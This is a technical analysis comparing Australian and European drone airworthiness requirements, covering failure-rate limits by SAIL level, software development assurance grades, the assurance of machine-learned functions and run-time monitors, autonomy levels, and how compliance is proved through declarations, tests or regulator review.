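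A control radio link that fails once in 100 hours is acceptable at SAIL III, where there is no limit for major failure conditions. At SAIL IV that rate is ten times too high, and the operator needs a better link or a second one. Two independent radios that each fail once in 100 hours would both fail in the same hour only about once in 10,000 hours.

Those radios might not be independent. If one voltage regulator powers both of them and the satellite receiver, its failure leaves the drone with no commands and no way to navigate home. A regulator that fails once in 20,000 hours would meet the catastrophic limit at SAIL III but not at SAIL IV. Adding a third radio to the same supply would not help. A fault tree would reveal this problem even without numbers.

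An aeroplane stalls if air flows too slowly over its wings, and an airspeed sensor that reads too high can make the autopilot slow a drone until it stalls. CASA says that incorrect air data in cruise would "likely" be a major condition for a fixed-wing drone, because the airspeed becomes harder to control. That classification is reasonable if the autopilot can detect the error, for example by comparing the reading with engine power and satellite speed. If it cannot, a stall at 120 m could destroy the drone, so the designer should assess undetected errors separately and class them as catastrophic.

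**Loss of propulsion.** In CASA's sample, losing the engine that pushes the drone forward is only a major condition, because the lift motors can keep the aircraft flying. The pipeline drone has no lift motors and must come down somewhere on the farms, so hazardous is a better classification, provided the autopilot can still steer. An engine that stops once in 5,000 hours would then be reliable enough for SAIL III but not for SAIL IV. The operator could fit a more reliable engine, or identify enough clear landing sites along the route to argue that the condition is only major.

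CASA does not require numerical proof at SAIL III or IV and calls the limits "indicative", but it also says that each failure condition "must meet" them. An operator may therefore be unsure what evidence CASA will accept in place of numerical proof.

### How a claim about residents changes the design

If the operator declares that nine in ten residents will be away, the pipeline drone moves from SAIL IV to SAIL III. It can then keep the engine that stops once in 5,000 hours, the single radio and the shared regulator. The designer also no longer has to carry out a system safety assessment or provide evidence of how the software was developed.

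This exchange is sound if the declaration is true, because although the drone may crash ten times as often, each crash endangers a tenth as many people. If the residents are at home, the expected death rate could reach one per 100,000 flight hours, ten times SORA's target. Because CASA does not ask for proof of the declaration, an unsupported statement about farmers can replace an engineering analysis of the aircraft. CASA could prevent this by requiring evidence, as JARUS does.

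### What industry asked for

Most of the 11 responses supported the draft, but many respondents asked what evidence CASA would accept and how to structure it. They wanted worked examples, templates and checklists, according to Unmanned Airspace's *CASA to fine-tune drone airworthiness guidance following consultation feedback*. Some said designers who use off-the-shelf components may be unable to get the design data. Others wanted to reuse evidence that CASA had already accepted, or asked how it would treat later changes to a drone.

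Some respondents feared that SAIL III and IV would come to resemble traditional certification. CASA replied that it did not want the requirements to be as rigorous as type certification, especially at SAIL IV and below. However, Australian Flying reported that Carbonix, a Sydney drone manufacturer, obtained its SAIL III approval through "years of work" with CASA. That work covered more than OSO #05, but it suggests that an applicant at SAIL III can face a long review even if the formal requirement is low.

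### The European requirement at SAIL IV

EASA's design rule Light-UAS.2510 sets the same objective. At SAIL III and IV, the designer must minimise hazards from probable failures, and it must be reasonable to expect that no single failure will kill anyone. The drone must also have a way to detect dangerous failures and alert the crew.

EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) explains how to meet the rule at SAIL IV. The designer lists all failure conditions but analyses only those that lead to a loss of control. Loss of control includes crashes, flights out of the planned volume, dropped loads and accidental parachute deployment. EASA excludes pilot errors from the assessment because other objectives cover them.

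EASA normally classes a crash at SAIL IV as hazardous, whereas CASA would class a crash that could kill someone as catastrophic. EASA reasons that only one loss of control in 100 should kill someone at this level, so a death is not the expected result. A crash becomes catastrophic if the same failure also disables a parachute that the operator relied on to lower the ground risk class. Another exception is a design that could kill the ground crew, for example by electrocuting them.

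This difference affects the single-failure rule. EASA bans single failures that lead to catastrophic conditions at SAIL IV, while CASA's draft applies such a ban only at SAIL V and VI. But most crashes at SAIL IV are not catastrophic under EASA's definition, so its ban rarely applies there, and a single-engine drone can be acceptable in both systems.

EASA is stricter about how often such failures happen. It expects a single failure that leads to a hazardous condition to occur about once in a million hours, and losses of control from all technical causes combined to occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. If an engine failure caused the pipeline drone to lose control, its engine would have to be about 100 times more reliable than CASA's hazardous limit requires. EASA accepts a qualitative assessment unless it is inconclusive, and then expects the designer to consider a calculation.

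The regulators also treat parachutes differently. EASA counts an emergency deployment as a loss of control, because the parachute reduces the harm from a crash but does not make the drone more reliable. The operator gets credit for the parachute through a lower SAIL. CASA's draft allows a parachute to count towards showing that a hazard is acceptable under OSO #05. An operator could therefore try to claim credit for the same parachute twice, first to lower the SAIL and then to justify an unreliable system at that SAIL. CASA should rule this out in the final text.

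### The European requirement at SAIL V and VI

At these levels, the rule is close to the airliner requirement. Under EASA's *Special Condition for Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous conditions must be extremely remote, and major ones remote. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (February 2025) defines these terms numerically.

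| Regulator and level | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA, SAIL V | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| EASA, SAIL V | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| CASA, SAIL VI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| EASA, SAIL VI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

EASA is ten times stricter on catastrophic conditions, but CASA is ten times stricter on major ones at SAIL VI.

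EASA now presumes that losing the drone inside its planned volume will kill someone. An applicant can argue for a hazardous classification instead if operational limits protect people, for instance when a crash during take-off would happen on ground closed to the public. An applicant can also do so when the high SAIL comes from busy airspace rather than the population below. Accidentally activating a flight termination system counts as catastrophic, even though the system exists to protect people.

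The designer must analyze hazardous and catastrophic conditions both qualitatively and quantitatively. EASA also discourages designs in which a hidden failure could combine with a later one to cause a catastrophe. It prefers automatic monitoring to periodic inspections, because inspections can leave a failed backup undetected for weeks.

### Objections to the European limits

EASA received 106 comments from 12 commenters on the proposal for SAIL V and VI, and several called the limits arbitrary or too conservative. The aerospace company Thales pointed out that the limit of one in 100 million applies to crewed aeroplanes above 2,721 kg, whereas the drones in question weigh no more than 600 kg. It proposed a combined limit of one in a million hours for all catastrophic conditions, with a stricter limit for some of them.

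EASA rejected the combined limit for practical reasons. Engineers would have to analyse every system before anyone could tell whether a design complied, and a late change to one system could affect the allowance for the rest. Regulators also consider failure conditions individually when deciding on repairs to aircraft in service. They divided the airliner allowance into equal shares for much the same reasons.

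JEDA, a drone industry group, argued that an aircraft with nobody on board should not need to be safer than one carrying a pilot and passengers. It also warned that many drone components are too new to have reliability data. EASA replied that if a component's failure rate is unknown, the designer must assume that it will probably fail, and the component may be unsuitable for SAIL V or VI. This is reasonable for flights over crowded areas, but it favours manufacturers with large fleets, because EASA accepts service history only from fleets whose data the applicant owns or has permission to use.

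Another commenter, S. Pizziol, found an inconsistency in the definitions. If "catastrophic" means that someone is expected to die, the limit should be the same at every SAIL, because SORA's target for deaths never changes. A looser limit at SAIL V makes sense only if it applies to loss of the aircraft, since nine in ten losses there should kill nobody. EASA answered that it deliberately treats every loss at SAIL V as catastrophic unless the applicant shows otherwise. This works for an ordinary crash, but a failure certain to kill someone would still get a limit ten times looser at SAIL V than at SAIL VI.

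Commenters also thought the step from SAIL IV to SAIL V was too steep. EASA made no fundamental change but relaxed the development requirements for functions involved in major conditions. Thales had argued that overloading the pilot of a fully automatic drone could not cause a loss of control. EASA replied that major conditions also include those that reduce safety margins or the drone's separation from other aircraft.

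### Nobody on board, or less proof

An airliner's catastrophic limit is 100,000 times stricter than CASA's limit at SAIL III. Three differences account for the gap:

- A factor of 1,000 comes from SORA's assumption that only one loss in 1,000 at SAIL III kills someone. This follows from having no occupants and flying over few people.
- A factor of ten comes from assuming ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100. This suits a simple aircraft, but EASA concedes that a complex, highly integrated drone may have more than ten.
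- A factor of ten comes from CASA's decision not to reserve any of the allowance for human error and other operational causes. This is a less cautious calculation, and the absence of passengers does not justify it.

At SAIL VI the factor of 1,000 no longer applies, because SORA assumes that every loss kills one person on the ground. CASA's limit is still 100 times looser than an airliner's. Part of that difference may be acceptable because an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

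Several of the other differences exist because no one is on board. A designer can treat the loss of the aircraft as less than catastrophic, or rely on a parachute or flight termination system to limit the harm. The safety assessment also covers the ground station and control link, because the pilot depends on them. The tolerance of single failures at SAIL III and IV is partly justified by the low chance that the aircraft will hit anyone.

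SORA allows less rigorous analysis at these levels, and therefore a greater chance of missing a fault, because the fault is expected to do less harm. A qualitative argument may be enough for a simple drone, but it is not more accurate just because nobody is on board. Omitting a system safety assessment at SAIL III also makes a fault more likely to be missed.

### Cybersecurity

Failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. It might be very rare for the pipeline drone's radio and satellite receiver to fail together by chance, but someone with a jammer could block both. An attacker can also repeat a successful attack on every drone of the same type.

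CASA includes cybersecurity in OSO #05. Designers should meet the requirements that JARUS's Cyber Safety Extension sets for their SAIL, and CASA has a separate circular on the airworthiness aspects of drone cybersecurity. EASA leaves cybersecurity out of its means of compliance for Light-UAS.2510. Its code for large aeroplanes similarly covers cybersecurity in a separate rule, CS 25.1319.

The safety and security analyses still depend on each other. A security assessment normally uses the failure classes to identify which functions most need protection. EASA also requires a safety assessment of any equipment the designer adds for security. If the pipeline drone's manufacturer adds an encryption unit to the control link, it has to consider what happens when that unit fails and blocks the pilot's commands.

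## Assuring software that makes flight decisions

Limits on failure rates suit parts that wear out or break, such as engines and radios, but software does neither. A mistake in the pipeline drone's autopilot will have the same effect whenever the same conditions arise, in every drone running that version. A backup computer running the same program will go wrong at the same moment.

Testing every case is rarely possible. In its guidance for SAIL V and VI, EASA notes that a designer can test a simple system exhaustively, but that a complex one may have too many states to list or need too many tests. For example, three 16-bit sensor readings can combine in about 280 trillion ways. Trying each combination once, at a million tests a second, would take nearly nine years. Even that would miss cases, because the autopilot's response also depends on its previous state.

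Gathering evidence from flight experience is just as slow. The operator would need to fly about 300,000 hours without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours. The pipeline drone flies 500 hours a year, so this would take about 600 years.

Regulators look at how carefully engineers developed the software. The planned work of finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code is called development assurance. It is stricter when a mistake could do more harm.

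### What grades A to D demand

Engineers start with ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. They grade each function by the worst failure condition it could contribute to. They then write requirements for the function, check that these are correct and complete, and divide them between software and hardware. The software normally takes the grade of its function. Engineers develop it under the standard DO-178C, and complex electronics under DO-254.

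DO-178C lists objectives that the developer must meet but doesn't prescribe a programming language or method. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Grade | Failure condition on an airliner | Objectives | Checked independently | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's separate effect on the decision |
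| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |

The largest step is from grade D to grade C. At grade D, the developer plans the work, writes high-level requirements and tests the finished program against them. From grade C upwards, the developer also has to write detailed requirements and review the code against them.

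Suppose the pipeline drone must not stall because of a faulty airspeed sensor. The designer might require the autopilot to ignore any airspeed reading that exceeds the satellite-navigation speed by more than 5 m/s for one second. Software engineers turn this into high-level requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then code. Testers write cases for each requirement, for example to check that the autopilot accepts a difference of 4.9 m/s and rejects one of 5.1 m/s.

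Engineers record the links between these stages so that they can trace a requirement down to the code to check that it was implemented, and trace the code back up to find any functions that no requirement calls for. They must justify or remove those functions.

The airspeed rule is wrong even if the code implements it perfectly. Satellite navigation measures speed over the ground, so an 8 m/s headwind would make a correct airspeed reading look 8 m/s too high, and the autopilot would ignore the reading. Engineers have the best chance of catching this mistake when they check the requirement itself, before anyone writes code.

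The extra testing at grade A finds subtler errors. Suppose the drone should fly home only if it has lost its control link and has a valid satellite position, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". The drone still behaves correctly when both conditions are true or both are false. Testing those two cases exercises both outcomes of the decision, which is all the code coverage that grade B requires. Grade A also requires tests that change one condition at a time. One of them reveals the error because the drone heads for home when it has lost its link but has no valid position.

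### The grades in the Australian draft

CASA's draft annex on airworthiness sets a grade for each SAIL and severity class. EASA's guidance does the same for SAIL V and VI. A dash means the regulator sets no grade.

| Regulator and level | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | D | C | B | A |
| CASA, SAIL III | – | – | – | – |
| CASA, SAIL IV | – | – | – | D |
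| CASA, SAIL V | – | – | D | C |
| CASA, SAIL VI | – | D | C | B |
| EASA, SAIL V | – | D | C | B |
| EASA, SAIL VI | – | D | C | B |

Neither regulator asks for grade A, even at SAIL VI. Grade A adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks to grade B. The gap from grade A is much larger at SAIL IV, where software that could bring the pipeline drone down on a farmhouse needs grade D. An airliner needs that same grade for a function whose failure slightly increases the crew's work.

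Depending on the SAIL, CASA may accept DO-178C, DO-254 or ASTM F3201-24, a standard for the dependability of drone software. Designers can also propose another method.

At SAIL III, the software does not need a grade, but CASA still expects the designer to show how the drone behaves in likely failures, for example through flight tests or simulation. The limit on catastrophic failures also applies, and only development evidence or a very long flight record can show whether the software meets it. A light software requirement at SAIL III would therefore be better than none.

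The European standards body EUROCAE has drafted a document, ED-356, that might be suitable for assuring software that makes flight decisions. *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) describes a minimum set of software development processes for lower-risk aviation, including drones in Europe's specific category, and leaves the detailed methods to the developer. The consultation ran until 24 August 2026.

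EASA also lets designers lower the required grades based on the system's structure. If a catastrophe could happen only after several independent parts had all failed, two of those parts can be grade C instead of B, and any others can be grade D. A designer can qualify for the lower grades by building two different programs for the same job, but not by installing the same program twice.

### When a function is learned from data

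All of this assumes that somebody wrote down in detail what the software should do. Suppose the pipeline drone's engine stops and a neural network uses the camera image to choose a field to land in. "Land where there are no people" is a clear requirement, but engineers can't break it down into rules about pixels. Instead, they show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights until most of its answers are right.

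Even a small network with three inputs, five layers of 50 nodes and five outputs has more than 10,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement that engineers could trace it to. Code coverage is also meaningless, because the program that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and a single picture may exercise every line of it. Tests could therefore reach full coverage without revealing that the network mistakes a pond for a paddock.

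The network's behaviour is also uncertain in conditions missing from the training pictures. If engineers collected all the pictures in summer, a flooded field in winter may be unlike any of them. The network will still produce an answer, often with no sign that the picture was unfamiliar. A small change in the image can also sometimes produce a very different answer.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully through requirements, that performance depends heavily on the data, and that operators can trust the output too much or too little. In its guidance on drone systems at SAIL V and VI, EASA does not cover machine learning and advises applicants to talk to the agency early.

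Using AI to write ordinary code is a smaller problem, because engineers can still trace and test the result. EASA told the conference that an AI tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA's main approach is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. When the agency first consulted on the idea, it said the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on data the system had not seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

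Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA expanded this into a W by adding steps for collecting data, training the model and verifying the training before engineers build the model into the aircraft's software. Engineers then verify the model again, because converting it to run on a small computer can change its outputs.

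The applicant also defines an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions the learned function must handle. For the landing network, the domain might cover heights of 30 to 120 m, daylight, dry weather and certain crops. This definition guides the choice of training data, as Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*.

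EASA then wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. This works for a few variables. But six variables with ten steps each produce a million boxes, and ten variables produce ten billion, so most boxes will never contain a photograph.

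EASA's rules for AI are unfinished. EASA wrote in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

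Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported EASA's earlier plan to finalize rules for these kinds of AI by 2026 and for advanced automation by 2028. EASA is unlikely to meet the 2026 date.

So far, only guidance covers advanced automation. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent, and it took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, describes the paper's proposal for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce its required assurance level by one grade, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Traditional certification gives no such credit. The idea has some appeal for the landing network, since the alternative may be a drone that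 glides into whatever is ahead. But the designer would have to measure the benefit in emergencies, which are rare.

### The joint standard and the American roadmap

Applicants also need an accepted procedure for doing the work. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are jointly writing one, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls AS6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's latest annual report (2026) still listed it as under development, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it marked as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

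The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates AI that engineers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. With frozen AI, the aircraft flies with the same model that the engineers tested. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It is a plan for developing policy, so applicants cannot comply with it as they could with DO-178C.

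### A collision-avoidance network that corrects its own errors

Collision avoidance shows what engineers can achieve with a learned function when they know every correct answer in advance. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. Its designers calculated the best response to each situation and stored the results in tables. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 GB even after heavy reduction, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory.

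A neural network can approximate such a table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tested a way to correct these errors. They trained networks on simplified, open-source versions of the tables and checked every entry. Where a network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a small correction table, which they called a safety net. In flight, the system would check the safety net first and use the network only if the safety net had no entry.

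The horizontal version has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 situations defined by the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, for a total of about 2.2 million. The vertical version has nine networks and covers about 36 million situations. In the best designs, the networks alone were right at least 97% of the time. With the corrections added, the system matched the original table at every point. The horizontal version was almost 1,000 times smaller than its table, and the vertical version was more than ten times smaller.

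The guarantee has limits, however:

- It applies only at the points in the table. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings, an average of 9 degrees apart, and a real aircraft will usually be somewhere between them. An earlier study verified whole regions instead of points, but only for one pair of speeds and at the moment of closest approach.
- The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (61 m/s), about twice the pipeline drone's top speed.
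- The study assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, in controlled airspace where a pilot checks each instruction before following it. A crop sprayer over the pipeline might not broadcast.
- A correct answer means one that agrees with the original table. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net will preserve it.

The landing network could not use this method, because nobody can list every possible image of a field. Less critical functions may still be able to use something closer to the ordinary process. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that machine learning can fit existing development assurance up to grade C for some functions, such as recognising runway signs. At SAIL V, CASA's draft requires grade C for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, while EASA requires grade B. If CASA accepted the existing methods for machine learning,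 Australia could approve learned functions at a level of risk where Europe would need new methods.

### Monitors that take over

A designer can also leave the learned function partly unproven and limit the harm it can do. A separate, simple program called a run-time monitor watches the aircraft. If the learned function is about to break a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup developed under conventional rules. ASTM, a standards body, has published a practice for this arrangement (F3269), so designers can use it without waiting for the machine-learning rules.

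Suppose a learned route planner steers the pipeline drone straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 30 m/s. If the monitor and backup need two seconds to react, the drone covers 60 m in that time. A turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 159 m, so the monitor has to act at least 220 m from the edge. A 10 m/s tailwind increases this to about 330 m. Engineers can check these distances with geometry and flight tests, regardless of how the route planner works.

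The monitor must not depend on the same equipment as the function it monitors. If both use one satellite receiver and it reports the wrong position, the monitor will not detect the error. The backup must also be able to take over safely from any state in which it might be activated, including a steep turn or low speed. A monitor that intervenes too readily could create danger by repeatedly interrupting normal flight.

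Monitors work best for limits that are easy to state and measure, such as height, speed and position. The landing network is harder to monitor, because checking a field for people would require the monitor to recognise them, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid. The designer could instead give the monitor a list of fields the operator has surveyed and let the network choose only among them. This would prevent the network from choosing a school, but it could still choose a field with people in it.

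At SAIL VI, a function whose failure could be catastrophic would normally need grade B. EASA's guidance on independent parts suggests that the machine-learned part of such a function might need only grade D if a conventional monitor and backup were independent and each reached grade C. The applicant would need EASA's agreement, since that guidance excludes machine learning.

### Grading autonomy

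Regulators grade automation by how much a person still does, but they use different scales. The scale JARUS published in 2023 runs from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, full automation. At level 3 a person supervises, and at level 4 the person steps in only for exceptions. JARUS grades each function separately, so the pipeline drone's course-holding could be highly automated while the pilot still decides whether to abandon a flight.

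EASA's levels apply only to AI:

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1 | Helps with information or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees and can override |
| 3 | Operates with wide authority | Has a limited real-time role or none |

A legally autonomous drone has no EASA AI level if it contains no AI. The landing network could be level 2 while the pilot can reject the field it chooses. If the control link and the engine fail together, nobody can reject the field, and the network is effectively working at level 3. The designer should therefore assess it at level 3, which EASA's current rulemaking proposal does not cover.

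CASA lists "automation and autonomy" as an area of work in its long-term plan but doesn't define levels for it. An Australian applicant has to describe who or what makes each decision and agree with CASA on the evidence.

### Who is responsible without a pilot

EASA told the Asia-Pacific conference that authorities should ask applicants to say who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's concept paper offers two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in place of a person, similar to a run-time monitor with a broader role.

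Under the EU's 2019 regulation, the operator must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, make sure its procedures allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities. The proposed American Part 108 would place overall responsibility with the operator's operations supervisor, and neither rule would make the software legally responsible.

Operators can reasonably answer for decisions they control, such as the route, the weather limits and whether to launch, but they have much less control over how a neural network chooses a landing field after take-off. The manufacturer knows more about that choice, but under SORA the operator has to satisfy the regulator. An operator without a pilot should therefore want stronger evidence from the manufacturer than SORA's minimum, and contractual access to the training and test records.

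### Meeting SORA's objectives without a pilot

Several of SORA's operational safety objectives assume that somebody is flying the drone. At SAIL IV, an applicant for an autonomous pipeline flight might meet them like this:

| No. | Objective | Robustness | Possible approach without a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Suitable control link | Medium | Show that the drone can complete or end every flight safely without commands |
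| 8 | Sound operating procedures | High | Keep procedures for ground staff and turn the pilot's emergency procedures into software requirements |
| 9 | Trained and current crew | Medium | Train the people who plan, launch and monitor flights |
| 16 | Crew coordination | Medium | Set out how those people communicate with each other and with air traffic control |
| 17 | Crew fit to operate | Medium | Apply fatigue and fitness rules to the same people |
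| 19 | Safe recovery from human error | Medium | Make the drone reject errors from before take-off, such as an old map or wrong route |
| 20 | Suitable pilot interface | Medium | Assess the planning and monitoring screens |

Most of this is manageable because an autonomous operation still has people on the ground. Objective 8 is the hardest to meet. A human pilot can follow a written instruction to avoid a crop sprayer or abandon a flight in worsening weather, but the designer of an autonomous drone has to build each response and assure the software behind it. The drone would also have to avoid other aircraft without a pilot's help.

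The system safety assessment changes too. CASA and EASA define their severity classes partly by the crew's workload, which means little if no crew member can act. The applicant would have to classify failures by their effect on the aircraft, other traffic and people below. For example, the applicant could no longer use the pilot's added workload to classify a lost control link as a major condition.

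Removing the pilot can also make the remaining limits harder to meet. EASA allows designers to take credit for a remote crew that can notice a failure and correct it in time without exceptional skill. If a pilot would catch nine in ten false airspeed readings before the drone stalled, the sensor and autopilot could let through ten times as many false readings and still meet the same limit. Without a pilot, the designer needs better equipment or a monitor to meet it.

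## Proving compliance by declaration, test or regulator review

In type certification, the manufacturer shows that the design meets the requirements, and the regulator then makes its own finding. Under SORA, the proof that the pipeline drone's design complies can range from a signed statement to a file that CASA examines in detail.

### Three levels of proof

SORA grades proof as low, medium or high assurance. At the low level, the applicant declares that the drone meets the requirement. At the medium level, the applicant also holds supporting evidence, typically from tests, analysis, simulation or earlier flights. At the high level, someone other than the applicant validates the claim. JARUS assigns this validation to a competent third party, while CASA's draft annex on airworthiness assigns it to CASA.

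The annex covers three of the design objectives, and the proof it asks for rises with the SAIL:

| Objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: airworthiness design standard | None | Declaration | Evidence | Validation |
| 5: system safety and reliability | Declaration | Evidence | Validation | Validation |
| 24: adverse conditions | Evidence | Evidence | Validation | Validation |

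These labels understate CASA's involvement. Even an applicant who only has to declare compliance with the design standard must complete flight tests following a plan that CASA has agreed to. At the medium level, CASA assesses the evidence and may ask for a resubmission. At the high level, it makes a "comprehensive assessment", but the annex does not explain how much more thorough this is.

In type certification, the applicant shows that the design complies and the regulator then makes its own finding. A declaration normally omits the finding, because CASA accepts the designer's signed statement unless it decides to ask for the supporting file. Type certification is partly similar, since CASA's certification staff only spot-check data from people they trust. But they know those people from earlier projects, and many drone manufacturers have no such record.

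Anyone who buys a type-certified aircraft can rely on the regulator's finding about its design, whereas evidence under SORA supports a particular application. CASA has said it will address the reuse of accepted evidence as it develops AusSORA.

### Choosing and tailoring a design standard

Objective 4 (OSO #04) first applies at SAIL IV. It requires the designer to follow an airworthiness design standard, which sets minimum requirements for areas such as structure, handling, propulsion and emergency equipment. CASA lists eight standards as potentially suitable: EASA's special condition for light drones, three standards from ASTM, two from JARUS and two from NATO. An applicant can propose another, or adapt parts of a conventional code such as Part 23. For the pipeline drone, EASA's special condition would be a sensible start because the designer could reuse much of the evidence in Europe.

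The designer then tailors the standard into a compliance basis, the list of requirements that the drone must meet. A requirement to measure stall speed applies only to fixed-wing aircraft, and one on continuous icing applies only if the drone may fly in known icing. The designer can also argue that a numerical failure analysis is disproportionate at a low SAIL. Each change needs a technical reason and CASA's acceptance. The basis must still cover every component whose failure would significantly impair the operator's ability to keep losses of control within the SAIL's limit.

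The compliance basis serves the same purpose as a certification basis, but the applicant has more freedom over its content. In type certification, every applicant must meet the code's level of safety, whereas under OSO #04 the designer may relax a requirement because the operation is less dangerous. Two drones that follow the same published standard may therefore meet quite different requirements, and a buyer would have to read each drone's compliance basis to find out which requirements it meets.

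The designer records the outcome in a compliance summary. CASA suggests the same five columns that it recommends for type certification. Part of the pipeline drone's summary might look like this:

| Requirement | Declaration | Method | References | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings withstand flight loads | Complies | Analysis and test | | Ground test to 1.5 times the highest expected load |
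| Stall speed | Complies | Test | | Measured in flight at full weight |
| Recovery from a spin | Complies | Equivalent safety | | Parachute used instead |
| Continuous icing | Not applicable | | | Flight manual forbids flight in icing |
| Engine endurance | Open | Test | | Bench run unfinished |

The parachute entry follows one of CASA's examples. The final version cannot contain open entries. At SAIL IV, the designer can usually leave the references column empty, as here, and does not have to submit the supporting documents unless CASA asks for them. CASA would then know that someone had tested the wings but would not have seen the result.

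### Why CASA relaxed environmental testing

Objective 24 (OSO #24) covers heat, rain, dust, vibration, lightning and radio interference. These conditions can disable a system and its backup together. For example, two radios in the same compartment may both overheat.

JARUS requires high robustness for this objective at SAIL IV, but CASA lowered the requirement to medium. CASA said it could assess compliance at SAIL IV without requiring an environmental design standard or independent validation. Manufacturers could therefore avoid the formal environmental testing typical of type-certified aircraft. CASA describes the change as proportionate and flexible but gives no failure data to support it.

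The designer must still provide evidence that the drone works as intended in the conditions listed in its flight manual. The usual reference is DO-160G, a standard that sets test conditions and procedures for airborne equipment. At SAIL III and IV, CASA lets applicants adapt those tests and may accept partial qualification. It typically expects evidence on temperature, altitude, vibration and power supply from SAIL III upwards, and also on humidity and shock at SAIL IV.

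For rain, lightning and radio interference, the applicant can accept an operating limitation instead. The pipeline operator could avoid a waterproofing test by agreeing not to fly in rain. This works close to the launch site, but if a shower forms when the drone is 30 km down the line, it needs almost 17 minutes at top speed to get back. Radio interference is also hard to avoid on some routes, since CASA lists high-voltage power lines and mobile phone towers among the possible sources of strong fields. A limitation is easier to justify where the operator can reliably keep to it.

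### What failure-free flying can prove

CASA's draft requires "function and reliability" flight tests under OSO #04. The designer and CASA agree on the number of hours, which depends on the SAIL and the intended use. The drone must complete these hours without any failure that could cause loss of flight, loss of control or an unplanned landing.

A simple formula shows how much such a test can prove. If a drone loses control at a constant average rate r per hour, the chance that it flies T hours without doing so is:

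chance of no failures = e^(−rT)

This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A drone that loses control on average once in 1,000 hours would therefore have about a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without losing control. If a drone does fly that long without losing control, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one in 1,000 hours. For any other rate, the failure-free hours needed are also about three times the average hours between failures.

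| Rate to support, per flight hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours needed | One drone flying 500 hours a year | Ten drones flying 2,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | SAIL II loss of control | 300 | 7 months | 5 to 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | SAIL III loss of control | 3,000 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | SAIL IV loss of control | 30,000 | 60 years | 18 months |
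| 1 in 100,000 | SAIL V loss of control | 300,000 | 600 years | 15 years |
| 1 in 1 million | SAIL VI loss of control | 3 million | 6,000 years | 150 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | Each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner | 3 billion | 6 million years | 150,000 years |

A manufacturer with a small fleet can reach SAIL III by testing its aircraft, and a determined one could reach SAIL IV. Above SAIL IV, the test would take so long that the design would be obsolete before it ended, so manufacturers have to combine tests of parts with analysis. Tests can show how often each part fails, and analysis can show whether its backup is independent.

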